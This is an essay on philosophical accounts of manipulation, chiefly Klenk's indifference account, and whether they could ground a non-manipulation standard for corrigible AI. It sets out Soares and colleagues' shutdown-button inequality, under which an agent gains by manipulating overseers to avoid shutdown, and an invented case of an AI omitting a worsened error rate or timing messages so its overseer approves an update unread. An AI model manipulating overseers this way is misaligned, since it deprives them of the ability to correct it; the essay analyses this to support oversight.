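# Manipulation as indifference to reasons, and its use as a standard for AI

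## Manipulation, and why a standard for AI might avoid judging what is good for people

To manipulate someone, in the ordinary sense, is to change what they believe, feel or do by a means that is neither force nor honest argument. Examples include guilt trips, calculated flattery and slanted presentations of the facts. Until recently, philosophers seldom studied manipulation for its own sake. They discussed it mostly in medical ethics, where it may undermine a patient's consent, and in arguments about advertising. Conversational AI systems now raise the practical question of what rule they could follow to avoid manipulating the people they talk to. One family of philosophical accounts suggests that we could write such a rule without first settling what is good for those people, which is a much older and harder problem. On these accounts, the fault in manipulation lies in how the influencer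 chooses a means of influence, so an AI might avoid the fault while knowing little about anybody's good.

### What counts as manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) opens with the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to do one thing when she plans to do another. He has tried giving her reasons and failed. He might now make her feel guilty about her preference, make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his advice, or let her see that he will sulk and withdraw his friendship if she goes ahead. Irving is the influencer, Tonya is the target, and the guilt, self-doubt and sulking are his means of influence.

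Rational persuasion would have meant showing Tonya considerations that bear on her choice and leaving her to weigh them. Coercion would have meant a threat so strong that nobody could reasonably expect her to refuse. Several philosophers place manipulation between the two, on a scale of increasing pressure. But some influence that falls between them doesn't seem manipulative. A candidate who dresses up for a job interview gives the panel hardly any reason to think well of her and threatens no one, yet few people would call this manipulation. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, takes the example from Robert Noggle and warns that a designer who relied on the scale alone might forbid far too much.

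More exact definitions fall into a few families. On the hidden-influence view, manipulation is influence that the target does not notice and could not easily notice. Other philosophers say that manipulation bypasses the target's reasoning. On the trickery account, it is an attempt to give someone a faulty belief, desire or emotion. Pressure theorists start from nagging and emotional blackmail, and hold that a manipulator makes refusing harder, though not as hard as coercion would. On the indifference account, which Klenk defends, influence is manipulative when the choice of means is not explained by an aim to reveal reasons to the target. Irving's tactics show why no family has won general agreement. His sulking hides nothing, and he can plant self-doubt in Tonya without pressuring her. Some philosophers, including Shlomo Cohen, doubt that any definition will cover every case.

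All of these answer what the encyclopedia calls the identification question, which is what makes an influence manipulative. The evaluation question is when and why manipulation is wrong. Klenk makes much the same distinction. He imagines a digital health assistant that looks through a user's recent purchases and writes, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." A designer can ask whether that message manipulates the user without yet asking whether it harms her or whether better health would excuse it.

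It is useful to keep the questions apart because answers to the second vary so much with the case. Suppose Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city and Irving, an interrogator, has to find it. Few people would say that he acts wrongly, all things considered, if he plays on her guilt. Suppose instead that she has decided to leave an abusive partner but is wavering, and Irving manipulates her into holding firm. One can approve of that and still think it would have been better if he had found another way. A common view is that manipulation is presumptively wrong, but that strong enough considerations can outweigh the presumption and settings such as theatre and games remove it. Cohen rejects even the presumption because he counts much ordinary tact as manipulation, such as quieting someone's insecurities so that a conversation can go smoothly.

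Philosophers also disagree about why manipulation is wrong. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) sets out two explanations. The Kantian explanation is that manipulation insults a person's dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. The welfarist explanation is that it replaces a person's choice about their own life with the choice of an outsider, who probably knows less about that life. The welfarist objection applies directly to an AI that knows little about what is good for its user.

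### Corrigibility as a smaller goal

Research on controlling advanced AI gives a strong reason to want a test of manipulation that an AI could apply. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) expected that programmers would not specify a powerful system's goals perfectly the first time. A system with mistaken goals would by default resist correction, because it would achieve less of its current goals if someone changed them. Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates with correction despite that incentive. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it even as it builds new systems. An AI's overseers are the people with the authority to correct,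 retrain or shut it down.

Corrigibility looks like a smaller goal than good values. Human values are hard to write down because they are largely tacit, differ from one context to the next and change over time. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose to leave them out and train a model for one overriding purpose, its overseer's power to guide and correct it. In one of their training examples, an overseer tells an agent to throw away all the food in the pantry, and the agent donates the unexpired cans to a food bank. They mark this as a failure because the agent was pursuing something of its own. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, also favours corrigibility as an "amoral" target and gives a formal reason to keep the target small, which is that alignment runs into complexity barriers when the set of objectives grows too large,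 even for agents with unlimited computing power.

The ban on manipulation is an essential part of this proposal. An AI that can talk its overseers out of pressing the off switch has no need to disable the switch. Soares and colleagues show how the incentive arises in a small model. The agent acts once, the programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. If they leave the button alone, the agent scores by its normal goal. If they press it, the agent shuts down and receives a fixed payoff *c*. Now compare a default action with a manipulative one that makes a press less likely. Let *v* be what the default action is worth when nobody presses the button, *χ* the amount the agent gives up by manipulating, *p* the chance of no press after the default action, and *δ* the amount by which manipulation raises that chance. Manipulation has the higher expected value whenever

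$$\delta\,(v - \chi - c) > p\,\chi$$

The left side is the added chance of carrying on, multiplied by how much more carrying on is worth than shutting down. The right side is what the agent loses by manipulating in the cases where it would have carried on anyway. With the invented numbers *v* = 10, *χ* = 1, *p* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.4, the agent gains by manipulating if *c* is below 7.75. If the programmers set *c* too high, the incentive reverses and the agent gains by getting itself shut down, perhaps by alarming them on purpose. In this simple case, they can remove both incentives by setting *c* equal to the most the agent could get by carrying on.

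Soares and colleagues would rather build an agent that has no incentive to mislead its programmers. They reject the more obvious remedy, a penalty for manipulation, because an agent that still had this incentive would search for ways of affecting its programmers' beliefs that fall outside the penalty's definition.

But they also point out a limit of their model. An agent might go to extra trouble to make a new subsystem corrigible, and the programmers, seeing this, might rightly decide not to press the button. The inequality can hold for that agent as well as for a liar. It includes only costs and the probability of a press, so it doesn't distinguish deceiving the programmers from giving them good grounds for confidence.

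### The objection that the smaller goal is no easier

Drawing that distinction may take much of the knowledge that corrigibility was supposed to make unnecessary. *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), by Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the 2015 paper, makes this point with a story. An ageing billionaire is dividing his estate among his grandnephews and asks his valet for the family photo albums. He has no time to look through them all, so the valet can sway the will by choosing which photographs go on top. Even a representative selection, which seems honest, requires the valet to decide what it should represent. The billionaire says he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows he also values flattery and could coax him into admitting it. Or the billionaire may be going senile and want to decide as he would have in his prime, which he misremembers. If he decides to leave the money to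 charity instead, but has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good, whatever the valet teaches him will shape the values he uses to choose.

Armstrong grants that an AI could learn to avoid a list of crude techniques, such as threats and slanted information, but the list is useless against a system that can bring anyone to any conclusion in an hour of pleasant conversation. He argues that one therefore has to judge by outcomes, comparing what the person ended up valuing with an idealised version of what they should have ended up valuing. An AI able to make that comparison has almost finished learning human values, and might as well act on them directly. In *How much can value learning be disentangled?* (2019) he adds that even a well-meaning AI, explaining something to a less intelligent person, will simplify, leave things out and choose its emphasis, as a clever manipulator does.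 Insisting on truth does not help, because one can manipulate people by choosing the order in which to tell them true things.

Steven Byrnes (2026) gives the fullest recent statement of the objection in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He argues that people's goals are under-determined and open to influence, and that part of the difference between "counsel" and "manipulation" is just that people use the first word for influence they like and the second for influence they dislike. He reviews attempts to define the difference and finds none he can use. Harms had admitted in 2024 that he knew no formal way to separate the two, and suggested as a stopgap that designers penalise an AI for either, measured against the values a person would have had if the AI had done nothing. Byrnes objects that plain facts can change what a person wants, though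 he later allowed that this may overstate the problem. The baseline could instead be whatever the person would conclude after unlimited reflection. That looks like Armstrong's idealised outcome again, and Byrnes wonders whether it is closer to teaching an AI human values than to defining manipulation.

In one good reply to Armstrong's argument, a commenter on his later post *General alignment plus human values, or alignment via human values?* agrees that any realistic safe AI will contain some information about human values. The commenter adds that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already contained a great deal. This does not mean that designers must build in all human values.

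Paul Christiano, whose version of corrigibility Armstrong was criticising, gave the most important reply here in the comments on *The limits of corrigibility*. He said that one can judge an AI by what it is trying to achieve, and need not choose between judging its surface techniques and its long-run effects. Another commenter applied the idea to the charity case. Suppose an AI in the valet's position persuades the billionaire to focus on administrative costs. It is not corrigible if its motive is to make charities easier for it to evaluate, but it may well be if it is responding to his frugality, even though the conversation could be word for word the same.

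In the same discussion, Wei Dai described an AI with an uneven grasp of moral philosophy that answers every question honestly and still convinces its user of something false. Christiano accepted that this could happen. He wanted an AI that helps people in the way they want to be helped, and did not expect it to rule out moral error. The concession does little to weaken his position, since a rule against manipulation can be worth having even if it doesn't guarantee that people end up right.

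Byrnes also considers a rule about aims: the AI should supply relevant information without caring what the person ends up wanting. He thinks this rule fits ordinary intuitions but rejects it, because people will need AI to explain difficult and unwelcome truths, and an AI that does not care whether its listener has understood will explain them badly. He adds that the AI cannot care only about the listener's beliefs, because beliefs and desires are entangled. This is a serious argument against an AI with no aim at all concerning the listener's mind. It has less force against the indifference account, in which "indifference" means the manipulator's lack of concern for reasons. An AI could avoid manipulation in this sense and still care very much whether its listener understood.

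### Three places where values could enter

A value-light standard is a rule that an AI can follow without knowing what is good for people or what they ultimately value. The AI may still need to know a fair amount about the people it deals with. Whether a ban on manipulation can be value-light depends on where it requires judgements of value, and Klenk's example of a health assistant helps to locate them.

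Some definitions of manipulation require a judgment about what is good for the target. On these definitions, whether an assistant manipulates a user by shaming her about a meal depends partly on whether she would be better off eating something else. The philosopher Anne Barnhill, for example, defines manipulation as making someone fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion in ways that are typically not in her self-interest. An AI using that definition would need a view of the user's interests before it could tell whether it was manipulating her. The indifference account doesn't refer to the target's interests, so a designer can ask why the assistant chose shame without knowing whether the meal was bad for her.

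This standard may still depend on judgments of value, however, because something has to settle what counts as a reason. Revealing a reason means helping someone recognise and respond to a consideration that supports an action, belief or feeling. The salt in the meal clearly counts for a user who worries about her blood pressure. It is harder to say whether her mother's disapproval is a reason, or whether shame is ever a fitting response to what she eats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists objective, subjective, moral and prudential notions of reason, among others, and says that accounts of manipulation as interference with reasons are hard to evaluate until their defenders specify which notion they mean. The choice is critical for an AI. If the user's reasons depend on what she already cares about, the assistant has to find out what that is, but if they depend on what is truly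 worth caring about, Armstrong's objection applies in full.

The evaluation question, of when manipulation matters morally, remains. Someone has to decide, for example, whether the assistant may shame a user whose life depends on her diet. Designers can keep that decision away from the AI by forbidding manipulation outright, but the AI will then sometimes hold back where a person would rightly go ahead, in emergencies and in the small acts of tact that Cohen has in mind. This drawback seems acceptable when the AI is dealing with its overseers, because an AI that manipulates them whenever it judges the cause good enough is making a decision that a corrigible system leaves to them.

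## The indifference account: influence not chosen to reveal reasons

The central idea of the indifference account goes back to a 1995 essay on politics by the philosopher Claudia Mills. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Mills wrote that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". A politician with this attitude picks whichever argument will move the audience, and cares whether it is sound only if soundness affects the result.

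### Good arguments as levers

Mills concluded that manipulators pass off bad reasons as good ones. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, pointed out that this conclusion is hard to reconcile with her remark about levers. Good reasons can move people as well as bad ones can, so someone who cares only about what works will use good reasons whenever they work best, without passing off any bad ones.

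Gorin argued against the view that manipulation always bypasses or subverts the target's reasoning. One of his counterexamples is a candidate who is very sceptical about God but quotes Scripture to religious voters. This doesn't bypass their reasoning, because the plan works only if they infer that he is like them. A defender of the view might answer that he subverts it. Some manipulators subvert reasoning by stirring up a feeling that drowns out judgement, as officials do when they frighten the public before proposing a security law. Others exploit an existing bias. A doctor who wants an elderly patient to turn down a treatment can tell her that 10 percent of patients do not survive it, rather than that 90 percent do. In all these cases, the manipulator might still be leading people away from what they have good reason to do, and Gorin wrote two further cases to rule out this common feature.

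In "Global Warming", Candidate Green runs for president only because she wants to cut greenhouse gas emissions. She knows she would lose on that platform, so she asks polling experts what voters want. She adopts the popular position on every other issue, whether or not she agrees with it, argues for these positions persuasively, and wins. She then pushes through environmental policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin adds that the popular positions may have been correct. In that case, the voters heard good arguments for good policies and responded as they should. Green still seems to have manipulated them, because she chose which positions to argue for by their popularity.

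In "Trust Me", a speaker plans to tell a listener a lie in two months, one so outrageous that she would not believe it today. To build trust, the speaker spends the two months giving sensible advice, making sound arguments and true claims that are easy to check, and criticising other people when they lie. Just before the two months are up, the speaker has to leave the country for good and never tells the lie. Everything the listener heard was true and useful. But if she later found the plan in the speaker's journal, she could reasonably conclude that the speaker had been manipulating her all along.

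Neither case is quite as clear-cut as Gorin wants. Green's voters didn't know what she would do about emissions, which mattered to their choice. In "Trust Me", Gorin says that the listener had no real ground for distrust because the lie never came, but a person's intention to lie to you is arguably already a ground for distrusting them. Klenk's 2021 preprint *Interpersonal Manipulation* has a simpler case that avoids some of these complications. A politician discovers that voters care about the environment, gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins office, though she does not care about the environment at all. If she also keeps her promises, the voters get what they had good reason to want, and the only thing left to object to is why she chose those arguments. Some readers will see only ordinary campaigning here and suspect that an account that condemns her is too broad.

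Many accounts suggested that a manipulator must intend to lead the target astray. Marcia Baron, also writing in 2014, relaxed this different requirement. She thought "a combination of intent and recklessness" was enough (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The manipulator intends to get the other person to do what she wants, and is reckless about how she does it. She need not be aware of either the intent or the recklessness. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Joan seems to be trying to make them feel guilty, though she does not consciously intend to.

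Baron's formula does not specify what the manipulator is reckless about. A person can be reckless with someone's money or feelings without manipulating them. Klenk proposes that manipulators are careless about whether their means of influence reveals reasons to the target.

### Manipulation in plain sight

Klenk developed this proposal while arguing against the hidden-influence view, whose best-known defenders are Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum. Their view has a theoretical advantage because hiddenness would distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which both happen in the open.

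But much manipulation is not hidden. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows a case from Anne Barnhill in which Janice has booked a trip to New York and her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous. All weekend he keeps telling her how frightened her parents will be if she goes. Janice can see what he is doing, but she feels so guilty that she cancels. In another of Klenk's cases, Zaire is an expert in targeted advertising who has no plans to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she starts seeing advertisements for baby products all over the internet. She knows why and tries to ignore them, but she begins to have doubts. Klenk later added the example of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies, which can work even on buyers who know the trick. He also added the "roach motel", a service so tiresome to cancel that people give up.

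Klenk also argues that whether someone acts manipulatively should depend on what that person does, not on the target's luck or attention. Suppose a car salesman tries to sell a more expensive model by asking the buyer to imagine what his colleagues will think, and the buyer sees through it. On the hidden-influence view, which Susser and his co-authors defend, the salesman has not manipulated him, even though he would have done exactly the same thing with a less alert buyer. Klenk adds that this view implies that victims who could have noticed are partly to blame, and that it encourages governments to train the public to spot tricks when they should be restraining the people who use them.

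A defender can avoid this argument by saying that manipulation is *attempted* hidden influence. The salesman then counts as a manipulator whether or not the buyer catches him. Klenk concedes that this revision would answer the theoretical argument, and replies mainly that some leading defenders reject it. The examples are better evidence because they also count against the revised view. Mike makes no attempt to hide his influence, and a roach motel works even on customers who understand it.

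Klenk says that his account gives the right answer in all the cases of open manipulation he discusses. Whether it does so in Mike's case depends on the details. Mike's parental fear is arguably a reason for Janice to think again, and he believes that she ought to feel guilty about it. If he had told her once, so that she could take it into account, he would have been revealing a reason. But she learns nothing new from the fifth repetition, and he most likely carries on because guilt will make her cancel.

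If manipulation need not be hidden, it is harder to distinguish from coercion, and Klenk gives two accounts of how they relate. In *(Online) Manipulation* he allows that coercion may be a kind of manipulation, with force added. In the preprint he separates them, because a coercer cares a great deal about reasons. A robber's threat works by giving the victim an excellent reason to hand over the money. This uncertainty matters little for an AI, since any sensible set of rules would forbid threats separately.

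### Three definitions

*(Online) Manipulation* defines manipulation by two conditions. The influencer aims to get the target to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals to the target any reasons there may be to do, think or feel it. Klenk says a typical manipulator would have chosen the method even if it had not revealed those reasons.

Klenk's definition concerns whether the influencer cares about *revealing* reasons, which is different from caring whether the target *has* them. Parents often get a small child to do something the child has every reason to do, using whatever works because the child would not grasp the reasons. On Klenk's definition this is manipulation, though he suspects that it is often permissible. Conversely, a marketer who puts up a poster setting out the real benefits of a new medicine need not care about the lives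 of everyone who passes it. Klenk uses this example in the preprint against a neighbouring view, which he associates with Gorin, that manipulators are careless about whether the change they want is reasonable for the target. That view would require anyone who influences others to have goodwill towards them, whereas Klenk's requires only that they choose their method of influence to reveal reasons.

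He compares the manipulator's attitude with what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. Frankfurt's bullshitter does not care whether what he says is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, but a bullshitter says whatever suits his purpose, and some of it may well be true. Manipulators are similarly indifferent to reasons, so Candidate Green's good arguments do not clear her of manipulation. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, gives the example of people who share fake news to show which group they belong to. They choose a story for what it signals about them, whether or not it gives their readers any reason to believe it.

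Swindlers are surely manipulators, and Klenk argues that the comparison covers them even though they lie deliberately. In his view, hardly any swindlers deceive for the sake of deceiving. They want money, and would tell the truth if it earned them as much. A swindler can therefore attend closely to the truth while composing a lie and still be indifferent to reasons when deciding to lie.

The preprint replaces disregard with two conditions about what would have happened in other circumstances. Klenk calls them Negligence I and Negligence II, but since it is *violating* them that makes someone a manipulator, plainer names are easier to follow:

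- **Dependence:** if the method had not revealed reasons to the target, the influencer would have chosen a different one.
- **Success:** if the influencer chose a given method, that method would reveal reasons to the target.

Klenk added the success condition because of an imaginary case. Suppose you can influence Mr Spock, the logical officer from *Star Trek*, only by sending him written proofs, and that a proof always reveals reasons to him. Whether you meet the dependence condition depends on what you would have done if your proof had revealed no reasons to him, which is impossible. Logicians usually treat a conditional with an impossible "if" clause as true, so you meet the condition automatically. So nobody could manipulate Spock, however cynical their purpose. Klenk rightly finds this hard to accept, because people can manipulate others with good arguments.

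The success condition does not solve the problem, however. It requires the chosen method to reveal reasons, and in this case no method can fail to, because every proof sent to Spock reveals them. A cynical correspondent satisfies both conditions, so the account still does not count them as manipulative.

The preprint is also inconsistent about how the conditions combine. Under its formal definition, violating either one is enough for manipulation, but a later passage describes manipulators as violating both. Suppose an engineer sincerely explains a fault to a manager who cannot follow her. Her explanation reveals nothing to him, so she violates the success condition, and if one violation is enough, she has manipulated him by being unclear. Requiring both violations avoids this result, at least if the dependence condition is about what she expected her explanation to do. But then the politician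 with the good arguments is not a manipulator either, because her arguments did reveal reasons, and the account was meant to explain cases like hers.

Klenk's later definition avoids these difficulties. In *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, Klenk (2023) counts influence as manipulative when the influencer aims at some effect and does not choose the means in order to reveal reasons. He gives the example of a politician who puts a picture of "foreign-looking" people in an advertisement because it will inflame racial hatred. It is implausible that the politician chose the picture to show voters a reason. Only the influencer's motives matter on this version, so the engineer is not a manipulator, but someone who happens to reveal reasons while pursuing another aim is. Klenk compares this to deception, where a deceiver may accidentally get someone to believe the truth.

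This version also differs from the original definition in not requiring disregard. A cult leader might order his followers to boil their water, which prevents disease, but deliberately present the order as a test of obedience because followers who understood the reason might start to judge his other orders for themselves. He has made sure that his method doesn't reveal reasons, so he isn't disregarding whether it does. Taken literally, the original definition misses him, although Klenk's own gloss on it, a "lack of intention" to reveal reasons, would include him. The explanatory version includes him because an aim to reveal reasons has no part in explaining what he did.

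The table shows which cases count as manipulation under each definition, assuming that the dependence condition is about what the influencer expected and that the politician would have used her arguments as long as they won votes.

| Case | Disregard | Violates either condition | Violates both conditions | Explanatory version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sincere explanation that the target cannot follow | No | Yes | No | No |
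| Good arguments used only because they win votes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Proofs sent to Mr Spock only because they work | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| An order that deliberately hides the reason for it | No, read literally | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The explanatory version gives the most plausible answer in every row, but explanations are harder to check than conditionals. To find out why somebody chose a message, one normally has to ask what they would have done if things had been different. The counterfactual is therefore still useful as a test, even though it fails as a definition. Klenk (2024) treats it this way, as a first idea for putting the account into practice.

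The test is whether the influencer would still have chosen the means of influence if it had not revealed reasons. A "yes" points to manipulation, because revealing reasons made no difference to the choice. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk applies the test to the meditation app Headspace, which sends its users push messages called "Mindful Moments". He asks whether the designers would have chosen these messages if they had not revealed reasons for being mindful, and writes that the messages are manipulative if the answer is "no". He appears to have reversed the answers by mistake, which is easy to do. The designers he has in mind wanted to maximise engagement for commercial reasons and would have sent the messages anyway, so the answer that indicates manipulation is "yes".

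### An invented example: three messages to an overseer

Suppose an AI system has installed a software update and wants its overseer to keep it. The update lowered some error rates but raised one. The system can send one of three messages and has estimated how likely each is to win approval. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Message | What it does | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
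| A | Gives all the error rates, including the one that got worse | 55% |
| B | Gives only a rate that improved | 70% |
| C | Arrives at a moment when the overseer will approve without reading | 85% |

A system that maximises approval sends C. If the company doesn't let it choose the timing of its messages, it sends B. It sends the full report only when nothing else scores higher. What the overseer learns from a message affects the choice only by changing the number in the last column.

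On the indifference account, the choice of C is objectionable because the 85 percent fully explains it and an aim to reveal reasons plays no part. This holds even if the overseer would have approved the update after reading everything, and even if keeping it is best for everyone. It also holds whether or not the system has intentions in the human sense, since Klenk also allows a functional reading, based on what the choice of means was designed or selected to achieve.

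If the system instead has a more careful overseer, who reads everything and distrusts incomplete reports, the chances become 90 percent for A, 40 percent for B and 30 percent for C, and the same system sends A. Its message is word for word what a candid system would have sent, and the overseer learns everything she needs to know. Under the indifference account, the choice is still manipulative, as Candidate Green's was, because the system chose the true message for its 90 percent chance of success.

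This case also exposes a weakness in the counterfactual test. Suppose message A had revealed nothing, perhaps because the table of error rates was unreadable. The careful overseer would have rejected it, its chance of approval would have dropped to perhaps 10 percent, and the system would have sent B instead. The test therefore wrongly clears the system, because with an overseer like this, taking away the reasons also takes away the effect. To separate the two, one has to ask whether the system would still have sent A if it had expected A to reveal nothing but still have a 90 percent chance of approval. It would have, which shows that it is indifferent to reasons. The sincere engineer passes this improved test, because she would not have wanted her manager to agree without understanding.

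A candid system would send A to the first overseer as well, and accept the 55 percent. It could still want her approval, but the account requires that it choose its message in order to show her the relevant considerations.

Many designers would probably prefer a compromise in which the system first rules out any message that omits something relevant, then sends whichever remaining message is most likely to win approval. Suppose a table of all the error rates has a 55 percent chance of winning approval, and an equally complete summary in plain language has a 62 percent chance, so the system sends the summary. Under the original definition, the system does not manipulate, because it does not disregard whether its messages reveal reasons. Whether it manipulates under the explanatory version is less clear. An aim to reveal reasons explains why the system sent a complete report rather than B or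 C, but the summary's higher chance of approval explains why the system chose it over the table.

An example in Klenk's *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation* suggests a strict answer. An organisation decides to explain its algorithm to the public because it believes this is right, and then has to choose between text and video. It does not manipulate people if it chooses video because video helps them understand, but its good motive for being open does not excuse choosing video to win their favour. By the same standard, the system in the earlier example would have to choose between the summary and the table based on which the overseer will understand better, and accept whatever chance of approval comes with that choice.

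## The opposing view: manipulation as causing mistakes in the target

Many philosophers think that to manipulate people is to lead them into a mistake, such as a false belief, an unfitting emotion or a choice that they themselves think unwise. Suppose an AI system sends a careful overseer a full report that lets her judge an update properly. These philosophers would say that the system didn't manipulate her, since nothing went wrong in her thinking. On the indifference account, sending her such a report can still be manipulation.

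This view fits what victims complain about. When Shakespeare's Othello learns what Iago has done to him, his main grievance is that he believed a lie about his wife and killed her, not how Iago chose his words. The view also treats manipulation as closely related to deception, which is easier to define, and it doesn't count giving good arguments from selfish motives as manipulation.

### Trickery by the influencer's own standards

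*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) begins with varied examples of manipulation. A swindler poses as a police officer and gets a woman to withdraw her savings. Satan reminds Christ, who is fasting, that he could turn the stones into bread. An adult sulks until his friend gives way. The psychologist B. F. Skinner's students supposedly paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. Only some of these cases involve deception, so Noggle looks for a broader definition. He compares belief, desire and emotion to three levers with ideal settings, and defines manipulative action as the attempt to move someone's levers away from those settings, or further away if they are already off.

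A belief should be true, and a person should attend to it only if it is relevant to the matter at hand. Drawing attention to a red herring is therefore manipulation even if the red herring is true, and so is deliberately leaving out a relevant fact. A desire should match what the person believes she has most reason to do, so tempting people counts as manipulation. An emotion should rest on true beliefs, suit the situation and draw attention to what is important in it. In one of Noggle's examples, Jill is worried about layoffs at work while she and her partner Jack decide whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack mentions her job so that anxiety will make her easier to bully. He tells her nothing false, but he makes an irrelevant worry dominate the decision.

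Noggle admitted that nobody has a procedure for deciding what is relevant, and noted that this problem had long troubled researchers in artificial intelligence. Reasonable people also disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or only annoyance. His solution was to use the influencer's own standards. Klenk explains that this preserves the parallel with deception, which depends on what the deceiver believes to be true, and avoids having to say which norms are objectively correct. According to the abstract of *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, the definition also avoids difficult debates about autonomy, freedom and practical rationality.

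The trickery account may therefore require as few value judgments as its rival. To apply it, an AI would only need to know its own standards for what the target should believe, want and feel. Suppose the system that wants to keep its update treats the worsened error rate as relevant in its own assessment, but leaves it out of the report. It is then trying to get the overseer to attend to less than it thinks she should, and we can establish that without any view about what is good for her. Designers could look for this fault by comparing what the system considers in its own evaluation with what it tells her.

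The weakness of this version is that sincere influencers with bad standards don't count as manipulators. Suppose training had convinced an AI system that safety figures are a distraction. Under this version, it would not count as manipulating anyone even if it omitted them from every report. The same is true of a fanatic who frightens a crowd about a danger he believes in.

Klenk also asks whether the trickster must aim at a faulty state of mind as such, or only at a particular state of mind that happens to be faulty. The answer makes a large difference for a system that maximises approval. Such a system sends its message when the overseer will approve without reading, but it isn't trying to make her think badly, and it would inform her fully if that worked better. If manipulation requires an aim to produce a fault, the system is not manipulating her. If it is enough to aim at a state that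 falls short of the system's own standards, the system is manipulating her, provided it has standards for her decisions, and a pure maximiser may have none. The indifference account handles this case more easily because it depends only on whether an aim to reveal reasons explains the system's choice.

### Correct standards, interests and reasons

In 2015, Jason Hanna held that the fault must be objective. His version would not excuse the system that thinks safety figures are a distraction, because its overseer really is missing something relevant. But an AI applying this version would have to know the correct standards, which is harder for some faults than for others. The AI can check whether an error rate rose without taking any view about values. How much the rise should worry the overseer depends on the errors' consequences and how much those matter, so Armstrong's objection applies again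 there. Barnhill thinks ordinary usage is inconsistent about whether the influencer's standards or the correct ones count.

Her own definition includes only faults that usually run against the target's interests, so it would presumably excuse a friend who exaggerates a nervous speaker's talent just before she goes on stage. To apply it, an AI would need to know the target's interests as well as the ideals for her beliefs, desires and emotions. The definition also suits overseers badly, because it might excuse an AI that misleads its overseer into keeping a harmful update. The overseer may lose little, while the people who use the system lose a great deal.

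Massimo Renzo offers the most developed account in this family that refers directly to reasons. In a 2025 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he wrote that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts "to adequately respond to their reasons for action", to make them fall short. A person can fall short by not doing what she has reason to do, or by doing it for the wrong reason. The second possibility lets Renzo condemn someone who tricks people into acting well. He thinks that manipulators exploit their targets' reasoning rather than bypass it. They make a person's own ability to respond to reasons serve somebody else's ends, which helps explain why victims feel used. Renzo applies this even to a manipulator who only wants you to reach a goal of your own, because that person has still imposed an end on you, namely that you reach it.

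To apply Renzo's account, an AI would have to know which reasons the target has and which of them she ought to act on. How hard that is depends on which notion of a reason the designers adopt, as it does for the indifference account. But Renzo faults the manipulator for interfering with the target's reasoning, while Klenk's manipulator may be at fault only for having no interest in helping it.

### Emotional blackmail, peer pressure and the school cafeteria

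Klenk argues against the trickery account mainly by giving cases that he thinks it misses. In the first, Carola's husband Mark, a terrible cook who takes rejection badly, tells her at lunch that he will hurt himself unless she eats. In the second, Taylor finds a cheap room in a fraternity house where everyone drinks heavily. He hates drinking but feels he must join in to keep the room. In the third, the manager of a school cafeteria knows that the position of food affects what students choose, so he arranges it to promote the healthy dishes. All three look like manipulation to Klenk, but he finds no one in them trying to produce a faulty belief, desire or emotion.

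The trickery account can explain some similar cases. In 1996, Noggle analysed sulking using the example of a couple who have agreed to take turns choosing where to eat. It is Gretel's turn, but Hansel sulks so that she will give his preference more weight than he knows it deserves. Many guilt trips work the same way. Mark's threat is different because Carola need not overrate anything. If he means what he says, the danger to him is real and highly relevant to whether she should eat her lunch.

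Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, acknowledged that nagging and peer pressure seem manipulative although they need not be deceptive or hidden. His later mistake account, set out in a 2025 book, is meant to cover them. It defines manipulation as influence that operates by inducing a mistake. The mistake can be a faulty state of mind, as before, but it can also be akrasia, or weakness of will, which means acting against one's own better judgement. A father whose child nags him for an ice cream may buy it for the sake of peace while still believing that he shouldn't. He has no false belief, but he has chosen wrongly by his own standards. The mistake account extends Noggle's 1996 treatment of temptation as a kind of akrasia.

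This addition requires little of an AI. To know whether it is exploiting the target's weakness of will, it has to know what she herself thinks best, but it doesn't have to judge what is good for her. An assistant fails this test if it keeps asking a user to reconsider cancelling a subscription until she gives up, even though she still thinks she ought to cancel.

It is less clear that pressure always works through weakness of will. Noggle himself writes in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article that it remains to be seen whether this claim will convince, and he cites doubts raised by Cohen. Klenk's cases illustrate the difficulty. Carola may sensibly decide that a bad lunch is better than an injured husband. Taylor may decide that a cheap room is worth some unwanted beer. If so, they act on their better judgement, and the pressure has not caused a mistake. Noggle could answer that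 when pressure makes giving in the sensible choice, it is coercion or a hard bargain rather than manipulation. That is plausible for Mark's threat but less so for Taylor's housemates, because it implies that they stop being manipulative once they make the consequences of refusing bad enough.

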